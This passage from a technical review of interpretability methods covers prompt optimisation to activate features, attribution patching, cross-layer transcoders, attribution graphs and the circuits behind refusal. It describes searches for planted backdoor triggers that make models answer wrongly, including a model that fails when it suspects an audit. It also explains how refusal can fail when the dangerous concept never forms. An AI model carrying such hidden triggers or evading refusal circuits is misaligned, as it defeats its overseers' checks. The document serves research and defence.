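All these tests depend on texts that somebody collected or thought of. Another approach is to let an algorithm construct a text that makes the feature as active as possible. Researchers have long done this with images, but a token cannot change gradually as a pixel can. A common solution, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), works in steps:

1. Run a prompt through the model and use gradients to estimate how much each possible token replacement would raise the feature's activation.
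2. Choose some of the promising replacements at random and run the resulting prompts.
3. Keep the best prompt and repeat.

GCG usually produces gibberish. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) introduced evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which also rewards natural text. It keeps several prompts at once and scores each by

score = activation − λ × average cross-entropy

where cross-entropy measures how improbable the model finds each token. Each prompt has a different λ, so some end up strange but highly activating, and others more natural but weaker.

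Graham and colleagues tested EPO on 205 features from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. For 95% of the features, EPO found a text that was about as predictable as human writing and activated the feature more strongly than any example in the text collection. The strongest example in a collection therefore usually activates a feature much less than other text can. GPT-4o, given each feature's label and top examples and asked to write an activating text, beat the strongest example for only 17% of the features.

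Optimisation is also unreliable. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompts, and the final activations typically differed by 20% of the feature's maximum in the text collection. The search often stops at a prompt that no single replacement can improve, even though much better prompts exist. Their method, ADAPT, first builds several promising prompts and then refines them separately. It reached a higher activation than GCG for 70% of 486 features in Gemma 2 2B. Since a run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, a researcher studying a single feature can do many runs from different starting points.

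The two teams disagree about how much fluency matters. Cardoso and colleagues found that people could interpret GCG prompts more easily when the prompts activated the feature more strongly, and that a fluency penalty did not help. Graham and colleagues argue that natural text is more likely to occur in deployment. Both can be right, since a garbled prompt may reveal which words activate a feature without showing that a user would ever write them.

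When several kinds of input can activate a feature, the text that activates it most strongly is not always the most useful result. A search on the toy feature might find only stories about deception and miss inputs that activate the feature in the assistant's turn. One remedy is to fix the deployment format, exclude stories, and let the algorithm change only the user's message.

### Agents that propose and test hypotheses

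Language models can also run the whole cycle of proposing and testing explanations. In Han and colleagues' system, GPT-5 reads ten top examples and proposes four explanations. It then writes a test text for each, receives the feature's activation on that text, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. Han and colleagues compared the final labels with ordinary labels that GPT-5 wrote in one step. They measured how reliably text written from a label activated the feature ("generative accuracy") and how well the label predicted activations on existing text ("predictive accuracy"). The table gives their results at layer 23.

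| Model | Generative accuracy, one-step → tested | Predictive accuracy, one-step → tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.65 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.64 → 0.67 |

The one-step labels for Qwen and Gemma worked almost as well as the tested ones for predicting existing activations, but much worse for writing new text that activates the feature. A label can apparently pass the usual test of predicting existing activations while leaving out a condition required for the feature to activate. Han and colleagues tested only ten features at each layer, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even with the tested labels, new text written for the Qwen features usually failed to activate them.

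Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model revised the labels. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because up to four revised labels competed with each original. If four revised labels and the original were all equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79% is therefore about what chance would produce, and GPT-4o mini's 64% is lower than that.

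Their agent does keep rival explanations, which is useful. For one feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" both remained plausible, so the agent reported that the feature had more than one meaning. The two-route feature in the toy example needs this kind of answer. However, an agent can only test the explanations its language model produces, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that such models are worse at devising tests for abstract or context-dependent features.

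Combining the approaches helps somewhat. Graham and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite EPO's prompts every 50 steps, and EPO then continued refining them. This did better than plain EPO on 57% of features and worse on 38%.

### When a search finds nothing

Finding one text that activates the feature proves that a trigger exists, and anyone with the model can check the result. A failed search is much weaker evidence that no trigger exists, and its strength depends on how often the search would find a trigger if there were one.

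Graham and colleagues measured this with triggers they had planted. They trained three models to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", then used EPO to search for text that produced wrong answers. EPO recovered the one-word trigger in 5.1% of cases and never recovered the longer ones. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have about a 93% chance of finding the one-word trigger. For the longer triggers, the results give no reason to expect that more attempts would help.

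The difficulty is that part of a password may have no effect at all. Suppose a neuron computes

max(0, a + b − 1.5)

where a is 1 if "blooming" is present, b is 1 if "flower" is present, and both are otherwise 0. The result is 0 with neither word, 0 with either word alone, and 0.5 with both. An algorithm that changes one token at a time sees no improvement when it finds half of the password, so it has no reason to keep that half.

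Those searches targeted the model's answers, and searching for an internal feature may be easier. Graham and colleagues studied another model, which gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested an audit, and trained a detector for this trigger on the model's activations. When they optimised text to activate the detector, the model gave wrong answers nearly every time. An internal direction can evidently guide a search well if it responds gradually to parts of the trigger. But training the detector required examples of the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have.

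Random sampling can put an upper limit on how often a feature activates, which optimised texts cannot do because they are not a random sample. If the feature stays off in n randomly chosen conversations, then with 95% confidence it is active in fewer than about 3/n of all conversations of that kind. For 10,000 conversations the limit is 0.03%, which would still allow the feature to activate in about 300 conversations a day in a service that handles a million a day. The limit assumes that future conversations resemble the sample, so it does not apply to a user who is deliberately looking for the trigger.

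## Tracing one activation back with gradients

Once a researcher has a prompt on which a feature is active, the next step is to find which earlier features activated it. The direct method is to set each earlier feature to zero, rerun the model and check whether the later feature's activation falls. Hundreds of features can be active at every token in every layer, so this may take many thousands of runs for a single prompt. Gradients estimate each earlier feature's effect all at once, so starting the trace with them takes the least compute.

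### Scoring the earlier features

The target is the feature to be explained, and T is the total its encoder computes from the residual stream before ReLU, x · e + b. The researcher runs the prompt once, then uses backpropagation, as in training, to work backwards from T through the layers. This gives a gradient g for each token at each earlier layer. For each number in the residual stream at that token and layer, g contains the rate at which T would change if that number changed slightly.

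An earlier feature affects the residual stream through its decoder direction, so its attribution is

attribution of feature i = a_i × (d_i · g)

where a_i is the feature's activation and d_i is its decoder direction. The product estimates how much T would fall if the feature were off. It is better to explain T than the activation itself, because ReLU makes the slope of the activation zero whenever the target is off.

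Suppose the target is a feature for danger, and the prompt asks how to light fireworks at a party. The table shows three features at an earlier layer.

| Earlier feature | Activation | d · g | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Parties | 4.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Weapons | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

If the target's activation is 0.7, setting the fireworks feature to zero should turn the target off, because T would fall by 1.0. Setting the parties feature to zero should raise the target's activation to 1.1, because that feature partly suppresses it. The attributions do not add up to 0.7 because other features, the bias and the activity the SAE fails to reconstruct also contribute.

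Some researchers leave out the activation and rank features by d · g alone. The weapons feature would then come first, although it is off and cannot have caused anything on this prompt. This ranking finds features that would switch the target on if they were active. It can suggest new prompts to try, but it doesn't explain why the target is active now.

In a March 2024 update, researchers at Anthropic used the full formula to explain an output instead of a feature. To find out why a model continued "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" rather than "golf", they replaced T with the difference between the two words' logits. At the token "Jordan", halfway through the model, one feature had a clearly higher attribution than the rest, and its top activating examples included "layup" and "point guard".

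The formula compares a feature's activation with zero. Researchers can instead compare it with the feature's activation on a second prompt by replacing a_i with the difference between the two. The general method is called attribution patching, and it usually uses a second prompt in this way. Activation patching, the exact version, inserts the second prompt's value and reruns the rest of the model.

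### How closely attribution matches ablation

Templeton and colleagues compared attributions with ablations in Claude 3 Sonnet. On a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, they looked for the features that made Claude prefer "Sacramento" to "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers (Bryant's team). The same five had the highest attributions, in a different order. Activation alone would have been a poor guide, because the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th.

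Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features. In the case studies, attribution and ablation had a correlation of 0.8, which is high enough to use attribution for a shortlist, though the attributions of individual features can still be badly wrong. The paper also describes the Bryant example as somewhat cherry-picked.

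Other comparisons have given more mixed results. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task, mostly to find important attention heads. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. In GPT-2, one head's attribution was less than a quarter of its true effect, so the head ranked 27th instead of 7th. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, found a correlation of 0.946 between attribution patching and activation patching for one model. For another, the type of change with the largest predicted positive effect had a negative effect when measured.

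Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to curvature, which means that the slope changes as the component's activation changes. They estimate the curvature with an extra backward pass and add a correction:

corrected estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's activation, g is now the gradient with respect to that activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The correction reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6% in one Gemma task, but raised it from 22% to 47% in a Pythia task where the changes were too large for a single step. Splitting each change into five steps brought the error down to 18%. A correction that is large relative to the original estimate also suggests that the estimate is unreliable. At the recommended threshold, this check caught 89% of the seriously wrong estimates in one model, but most of the estimates it flagged were not seriously wrong.

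Tracing from one SAE feature to another is also difficult because features switch on and off. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A plain gradient prediction misses these changes because it accounts only for features that were already active.

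In one pair of SAEs, the median error of that prediction was 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li then added the predicted changes to every feature's score and picked the top k again, which cut the error to 0.121. For a target in a TopK SAE, a researcher should therefore trace the score before the cutoff and check separately whether the change would push the target out of the top k. The problem was much smaller in a ReLU SAE, where features switching on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

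### Saturation

Attribution can miss a cause entirely when the target is saturated, meaning it no longer responds to small changes in its input. Suppose part of the network computes min(1, s), which rises with s up to 1 and then stays there. One feature contributes 1.2 to s and another 0.3, so s is 1.5 and the output is 1. A small change in either feature has no effect on the output, so both attributions are zero. But removing the first feature lowers s to 0.3, so the output falls by 0.7.

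Attention can saturate too. If a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a slightly better or worse match hardly changes the weights, although a large change could shift the weight to another token. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that attribution patching misses such effects.

A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several strengths between zero and the feature's actual value. In the example, the slope is 1 while the first feature's contribution is below 0.7, and 0 after that. At ten evenly spaced contributions from 0 to 1.08, the average slope is 0.6. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 0.72, close to the true effect of 0.7. Integrated gradients do not help with redundant causes, where either of two features is enough to activate the target and removing just one changes nothing.

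The extra accuracy takes a lot of computation in large models. Zhang and Wang estimate that computing integrated gradients for every attention head in an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task. It may be more practical to screen with plain gradients and use integrated gradients only for the doubtful cases.

### From one feature to a circuit

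Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, extended attribution from single features to whole circuits. In this work, published at a conference in 2025, they trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. This gave them features at each step of the computation, unlike the single middle layer that Templeton and colleagues had studied. They then built a circuit in three steps:

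1. Estimate how much each feature affects a chosen output, and keep those above a threshold.
2. Estimate the strength of each link between an earlier and a later feature.
3. Keep the strong links, which form a map from the input to the output.

They estimate the strength of a link by multiplying three quantities:

link = (slope of the output with respect to the later feature) × (slope of the later feature with respect to the earlier one) × (change in the earlier feature)

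A researcher who wants to explain the later feature rather than the model's output can drop the first factor. The other two match the attribution formula, apart from the sign, which depends on whether the change adds or removes the feature. The researcher can then take the strongest earlier features as new targets and repeat the process back towards the input. Where a link skips over other features, Marks and colleagues subtract the effects that pass through those features to avoid counting them twice.

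They used integrated gradients with ten steps because plain gradients underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and in the early residual stream. Saturation may be part of the reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that a near-zero gradient produces a small score however much the activation matters. Researchers most need early features when tracing a cause back to the prompt, so underestimating them could end a trace too soon. Integrated gradients take more computation, but Pythia-70M was small enough to make them practical.

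One circuit explained how the model chooses the verb form in sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" and not "managers". Early features detected whether the subject was singular or plural. Other features detected the clause between the subject and its verb, and attention moved the information about the subject to the end of that clause, where later features promoted the matching verb form.

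The researchers measured how much of the model's performance remained when they replaced everything outside a circuit with average values. Fewer than 100 features and error terms could preserve most of the performance across the agreement tasks, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. But the 86-node circuit that they examined by hand preserved only 21%, so it is far from a complete explanation of how the model chooses the verb. Removing the part of the residual stream that the SAEs failed to reconstruct also severely disrupted the model.

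### The refusal direction

Chat models learn during training to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal signal behind this in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, and at each template token between the instruction and the answer, they subtracted the average residual stream for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones. They then chose the most effective of the resulting directions.

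Adding this direction to the residual stream made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The direction counts as a feature here, although it comes from comparing averages rather than from an SAE. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They also did not explain how the words of a request activate this direction.

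The last step is fairly easy to study because the residual stream is a sum, so each component's contribution to the direction can be measured separately. In one small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that the eight attention heads contributing most on harmful requests normally attended to the instruction. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that MLP layers contributed about equally on harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention heads contributed much more on harmful ones. Attention therefore seems to supply most of the difference. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also identifies heads that write to a common refusal direction, but cautions that this does not fully characterise the circuit. None of these results shows which concepts in the request the heads were responding to.

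### Tracing refusal back to concepts in the request

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, used gradients to look for those concepts in Gemma-2-2b-it, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They measured the strength of the refusal direction at layer 15, at the last token before the answer, and computed the gradient of that strength with respect to the residual stream at layer 5. They then took the dot product of this gradient with each SAE feature's decoder direction and summed the results over the prompt's tokens.

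The researchers wrote three harmless requests that they thought were close to the border between compliance and refusal. Gemma answered all three. The table lists the five highest-scoring features for each request and what happened when they steered with one of those features.

| Request | Highest-scoring features | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination, "pursue", military attack | Sexual content: refuses to write sexually explicit material |
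| A lab experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, medicine, complex causes and effects, apocalypse | Infectious disease: refuses, mentioning a dangerous pathogen |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Danger, scams, hiding, quality problems, fakes | Scams: refuses to explain how to scam people |

The researchers usually steered at a feature's maximum known activation and only on the prompt's tokens, so they did not directly alter the answer as Gemma wrote it. For the hugging request, they also measured the effect on the refusal direction, which was large for the three top features and smaller for randomly chosen ones. This is good evidence that activating these features can cause refusal. The features with the most negative scores represented harmless readings of a hug, such as social gestures, greetings and farewells.

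The match between each feature and the wording of the refusal is weaker evidence. A commenter on the post pointed out that a model may decide to refuse first and make up a justification afterwards.

The score leaves out the activation, so it doesn't depend on whether a feature was active on the prompt. Since Gemma did not refuse, the results cannot explain an actual refusal either. They show which concepts would have pushed Gemma towards refusing if they had been more active. To trace a real refusal, one would choose a request that the model declines, include the activations and then ablate the top features. Lee and colleagues suspect that gradients would work less well there because the refusal signal might already be saturated, but they did not test this. Integrated gradients would be a natural thing to try. (Anthropic later mapped the features behind a refusal by Claude 3.5 Haiku with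 an attribution graph.)

The researchers began the project as a two-week research sprint, and they list three main limitations. They chose the prompts by hand, so the results may not hold for ordinary requests. Adding up scores over all tokens may hide which token mattered. They also chose layer 5 arbitrarily, as a layer neither very early nor too close to layer 15.

The choice of layer can change the explanation. At a very early layer, the highest-scoring features may just represent words in the prompt, while close to the target they may be versions of the target. For some prompts, Templeton and colleagues found mainly features of the input or the output when they used attribution at the middle layer. They suspected that the interesting steps took place at other layers. Since one backward pass produces gradients for every earlier layer, a researcher with SAEs at several layers can compare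 the layers with little extra computation.

### Harm features and refusal features

Lee and colleagues identified concepts that could lead to refusal, but did not trace the SAE features in between. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked whether models represent harm and refusal separately, and whether one activates the other. They studied chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

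At each layer, they took the ten SAE features whose decoder directions were closest to the refusal direction. They then used attribution with integrated gradients to select the 20 most important features across all layers. They did this for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and the researchers called these refusal features. They treated category-specific features as harm features.

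To test the link, they forced the harm features down and measured the refusal features at the chat-template tokens after the request. The suppression rate is the share of the refusal features' original activation that disappears:

suppression = (activation before − activation after) / activation before

| Model | Harm features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 |

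The random set was 100 times larger, so the number of features changed cannot explain the difference. The researchers also intervened upstream, which is necessary to support a causal claim.

But the figures do not mean that harm features normally supply half of the refusal features' activation, because the intervention pushed the harm features to negative values, which SAE features never have in normal operation. The comparison with random features is also flawed. Yeo and colleagues chose all the harm features for their similarity to the refusal direction, so pushing them down may have partly removed that direction from the residual stream directly, which pushing down random features would rarely do. A better control would use features that are equally close to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm.

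Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that this way of selecting features may be suboptimal, and that their small set may have left out other important features. For example, a feature for explosives could activate refusal through several later steps even if its direction isn't similar to the refusal direction. Lee and colleagues' gradient method could find such a feature because it doesn't require the two directions to be similar.

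Both studies also assume there is one refusal direction to trace. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance, including responses to harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

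Steering with any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more often, with broadly similar effects on harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. For example, one led to safety warnings and another to short expressions of confusion. In the SAEs, the categories shared a small core of features and each also had some more specific ones, which may explain these results.

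Researchers should therefore specify which kind of refusal a trace explains. The features that activate the direction for harmful requests may have little to do with why a model declines an incomplete question, even if steering with the direction for either one makes the model refuse. Joad and colleagues examined SAE features only at the token just before the answer and left the earlier features that respond to the request itself for future work.

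## Building a graph of causes for one prompt

Gradient scores rank the earlier features that affected a target, but they don't show whether each one did so directly or through other features. A fireworks feature at layer 5 might raise a danger feature at layer 15 directly, or it might first activate an explosives feature at layer 9. An attribution graph records these intermediate steps for a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and each edge has a number that measures how much one node contributed directly to another.

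### Why clean links need transcoders

Marks and colleagues drew links between SAE features, but they had to estimate the strength of each link from gradients. The difficulty is the MLP layer in between. One SAE describes the residual stream before the layer and another describes it afterwards, and neither describes the neurons that did the work. Suppose one of those neurons computes

max(0, u + v − 1)

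where u and v are the contributions of two features, U and V. If both contribute 1, the neuron's output is 1, and removing U lowers it to 0. If V is off, the output is 0 with or without U. The link from U to any feature that depends on this neuron is therefore strong on some prompts and absent on others, and no single weight describes it.

A transcoder replaces the neurons. It resembles an SAE, but it learns to produce the MLP layer's output from the layer's input. In the example, a transcoder could learn a feature that is active when U and V occur together, and that feature becomes a node. U and V each add a fixed amount per unit of activation to the total that the encoder computes for the new feature. The new feature, in turn, adds a fixed amount per unit of its activation to later features that take it as input. The nonlinear step happens inside a node, and the links between nodes are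 simple multiplications.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) bases Anthropic's method for attribution graphs on this property. It extends work by Dunefsky and colleagues, who used a separate transcoder for each layer.

### Training a cross-layer transcoder

Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, whose features write to later MLP layers as well as their own:

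a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ is the list of feature activations there, and ŷ^ℓ approximates the MLP output y^ℓ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A feature has one encoder direction but a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to.

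Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

Σ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over features, while λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active.

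Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

CLT features can write to many layers, which makes the graphs shorter because models often amplify the same information layer after layer. One likely reason for this amplification is that the residual stream's vectors tend to grow through the network, so old information would otherwise fade in comparison. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of per-layer transcoders produced a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features at layer 1. For a prompt with an analogy about capitals,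 the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

The shorter CLT graph may also be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model works this way, the CLT graph is easier to read but gets the model's steps wrong.

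### Turning each activation into a sum

The researchers then build a "replacement model" by substituting the CLT's outputs for those of the MLP layers and leaving attention unchanged. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time cannot explain individual answers. Its errors also compound, because earlier errors alter the residual stream that later features take as input.

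For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore make a local replacement model with two further changes:

- They add an error term to the CLT's output at every layer and token, equal to the true MLP output minus the reconstruction.
- They run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at the values it produced.

The second change fixes the attention weights and the normalization divisor. A head's attention weights normally depend on the residual stream. With them fixed, the head multiplies each earlier token's vector by a constant matrix, but the graph then leaves out why the head attended to those tokens. Normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before a layer reads it. If the divisor weren't fixed, every feature would affect it and so change what every other feature contributed.

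The local replacement model reproduces the original's output on the prompt exactly. This is no evidence that the features explain the output, since the error terms would guarantee a match however poor the CLT was. The benefit is that the total computed by any feature's encoder is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, plus a bias if there is one. Each contribution from a feature is an edge in the graph:

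A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source feature's activation. The weight w(s→t) is a sum over all direct paths from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, through either the residual stream alone or the frozen attention heads.

This is nearly the attribution formula from gradient tracing, except that the backward pass stops at every MLP layer, so it counts only routes that do not pass through another feature. One backward pass from a target gives all the edges into it. Repeating this for the other active features can produce millions of edges, even for a short prompt.

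Besides features, a graph contains the prompt's token embeddings, the possible output tokens and the error terms. An error node can contribute to later nodes, but it has no incoming edges because the CLT doesn't model what caused it. The graph therefore treats the missing activity as fixed, although changing an earlier feature in the original model could change it. When a target depends mostly on error nodes, the trace ends there, as happened when Haiku refused a disguised request for malware.

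### A graph with four nodes

To see how the edges combine, suppose the target is the danger feature and the prompt again asks how to light fireworks at a party. The other nodes are the token "fireworks", an error node and a feature for explosives. Assume the biases are zero and both features exceed their thresholds.

| Source | Target | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "fireworks" token | Explosives | 1.2 |
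| Error node | Explosives | 0.4 |
| Explosives | Danger | 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2 |
| "fireworks" token | Danger | 0.2 |
| Error node | Danger | −0.6 |

The explosives feature has an activation of 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. It connects to the danger feature with a weight of 0.75, so it contributes 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2. The danger feature's activation is then 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.8.

To measure influence along all paths, Ameisen and colleagues first drop the minus signs and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. The inputs to explosives become 0.75 from the token and 0.25 from the error node. The inputs to danger become 0.6 from explosives, 0.1 from the token and 0.3 from the error node. These numbers form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

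Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of every two-step path. The path from the token through explosives to danger has a strength of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the corresponding path from the error node has 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The total over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In this graph the sum stops after A², because no path has three steps.

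| Source | Direct influence on danger | Through explosives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| "fireworks" token | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Error node | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The token looks unimportant if one considers only its direct edge, but most of its influence runs through the explosives feature.

The totals don't show whether a node activates the target or inhibits it. The error node lowers danger by 0.6 directly and raises it by 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 through explosives. Removing it would therefore raise danger from 0.8 to 1.1. To find the direction of an effect, a researcher has to go back to the original edges.

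The same numbers give two measures of how much a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes, which is 0.55 here. The completeness score gives each node partial credit for the share of its incoming edges that doesn't come from error nodes, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the target. Danger itself has a share of 0.7 and a weight of 1, and explosives has a share of 0.75 and a weight of 0.6, so the score is (1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.6), or about 0.72.

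For a prompt that begins "Examiner interviews are available via", the CLT graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs explained similar shares of each node's input, but the per-layer graph has longer paths, so error nodes can contribute at more steps. If 80% of the input at every step has a known source, 64% of the influence can be followed back through two steps and 41% through four.

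### Pruning with a feature as the target

Ameisen and colleagues normally build a graph to explain an output token. They rank the nodes by their influence on the likely outputs, weighted by each output's probability. Someone who wants to know what activated a feature should replace the outputs with that feature, as in the example above. Otherwise, pruning could discard the causes of a feature that was strongly active but had little effect on the next word. The method needs no other change, because edges into a feature have the same form as edges into an output.

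Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until together they account for about 80% of the total influence. It then multiplies each remaining scaled edge by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the strongest edges until they account for 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The researchers chose both thresholds by hand. For one prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, different node thresholds gave these results:

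| Share of influence kept | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

A node's absence from a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that it played no part. In the four-node example, the 80% rule would keep the explosives feature and the token but drop the error node, even though removing the error node from the computation would raise the target's activation by more than a third. Inhibitors are easy to overlook even without pruning, so it makes sense to inspect the strongest negative edges into the target before pruning.

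Fifty-five nodes are still a lot to follow, so researchers usually combine features that play the same role on a prompt into groups called supernodes. In an acronym prompt about a "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to different forms of the word "digital". Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three features into one supernode.

Grouping is also necessary because many CLT features are too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough, so a diagram with five boxes involves many human decisions about which features belong together.

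### How a direct request led to refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the CLT with 30 million features. One of their graphs concerns a direct request for help making a bomb, which Haiku refused. With the features grouped, the main path is:

the word "bomb" → making a bomb → dangerous request → harmful request → refusal

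The first group responds to a word that could also appear in a history lesson. The second responds to a specific act, so its activation also depends on other words in the request. The next two groups are increasingly general, and the harmful-request features activate the refusal features. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections into the harmful-request features across prompts and found that they came from features for many specific kinds of harm. Other dangerous requests therefore probably follow the same path from the harmful-request features onward.

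For this prompt, the graph shows the steps from a harmful concept to refusal, which neither Lee and colleagues nor Yeo and colleagues traced. It also helps explain how refusal can fail. When a prompt never led the model to represent the dangerous word as a whole, nothing activated the first features in the chain, so the later ones stayed off.

The step for a specific act may exist for a mathematical reason, which is easiest to see in arithmetic. Suppose a feature receives a separate contribution from each of two digits and is active when their total exceeds a threshold. If it is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Both pairs of sums contain the same four digits in the same positions, so their total contributions are equal. If both sums in the first pair exceed the threshold, at least one in the second must too. A feature for "the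 sum is 5" therefore can't be computed directly from the digits in this way.

Haiku handles this with intermediate features. For 36 + 59, one group responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and activates features for sums ending in 5. Other features estimate the rough size of the answer, and combining the last digit with the rough size gives 95. Detecting dangerous requests is a similar problem, since the danger often lies in a combination of words that are harmless separately. The model could plausibly recognise particular combinations first, before activating a general feature for dangerous requests.

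Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even those graphs cover a small part of what the model did. The graphs also describe the local replacement model, so a proposed path remains a hypothesis until someone changes one of its features in the original model and observes the predicted effects.

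### Problems with reading the graph

Researchers can usually give a feature a plausible name, but they often can't interpret the edges between features. Ameisen and colleagues took a feature that promotes the name of a game and listed the features with the largest weights to and from it. Many had no clear relation to games. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost any two have some connection, even if they are never active together. A graph for one prompt leaves out the inactive features, which removes much of this interference. But if two unrelated features are both active on the prompt, the graph will still show an edge between them.

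An edge that makes sense can still explain little, because it combines everything the source feature writes across several layers and everything that attention heads carry from one token to another. An edge of 1.2 from "making a bomb" to "dangerous request" measures how much the first feature contributed to the second, but doesn't show which aspect of the first feature's output the second responded to.

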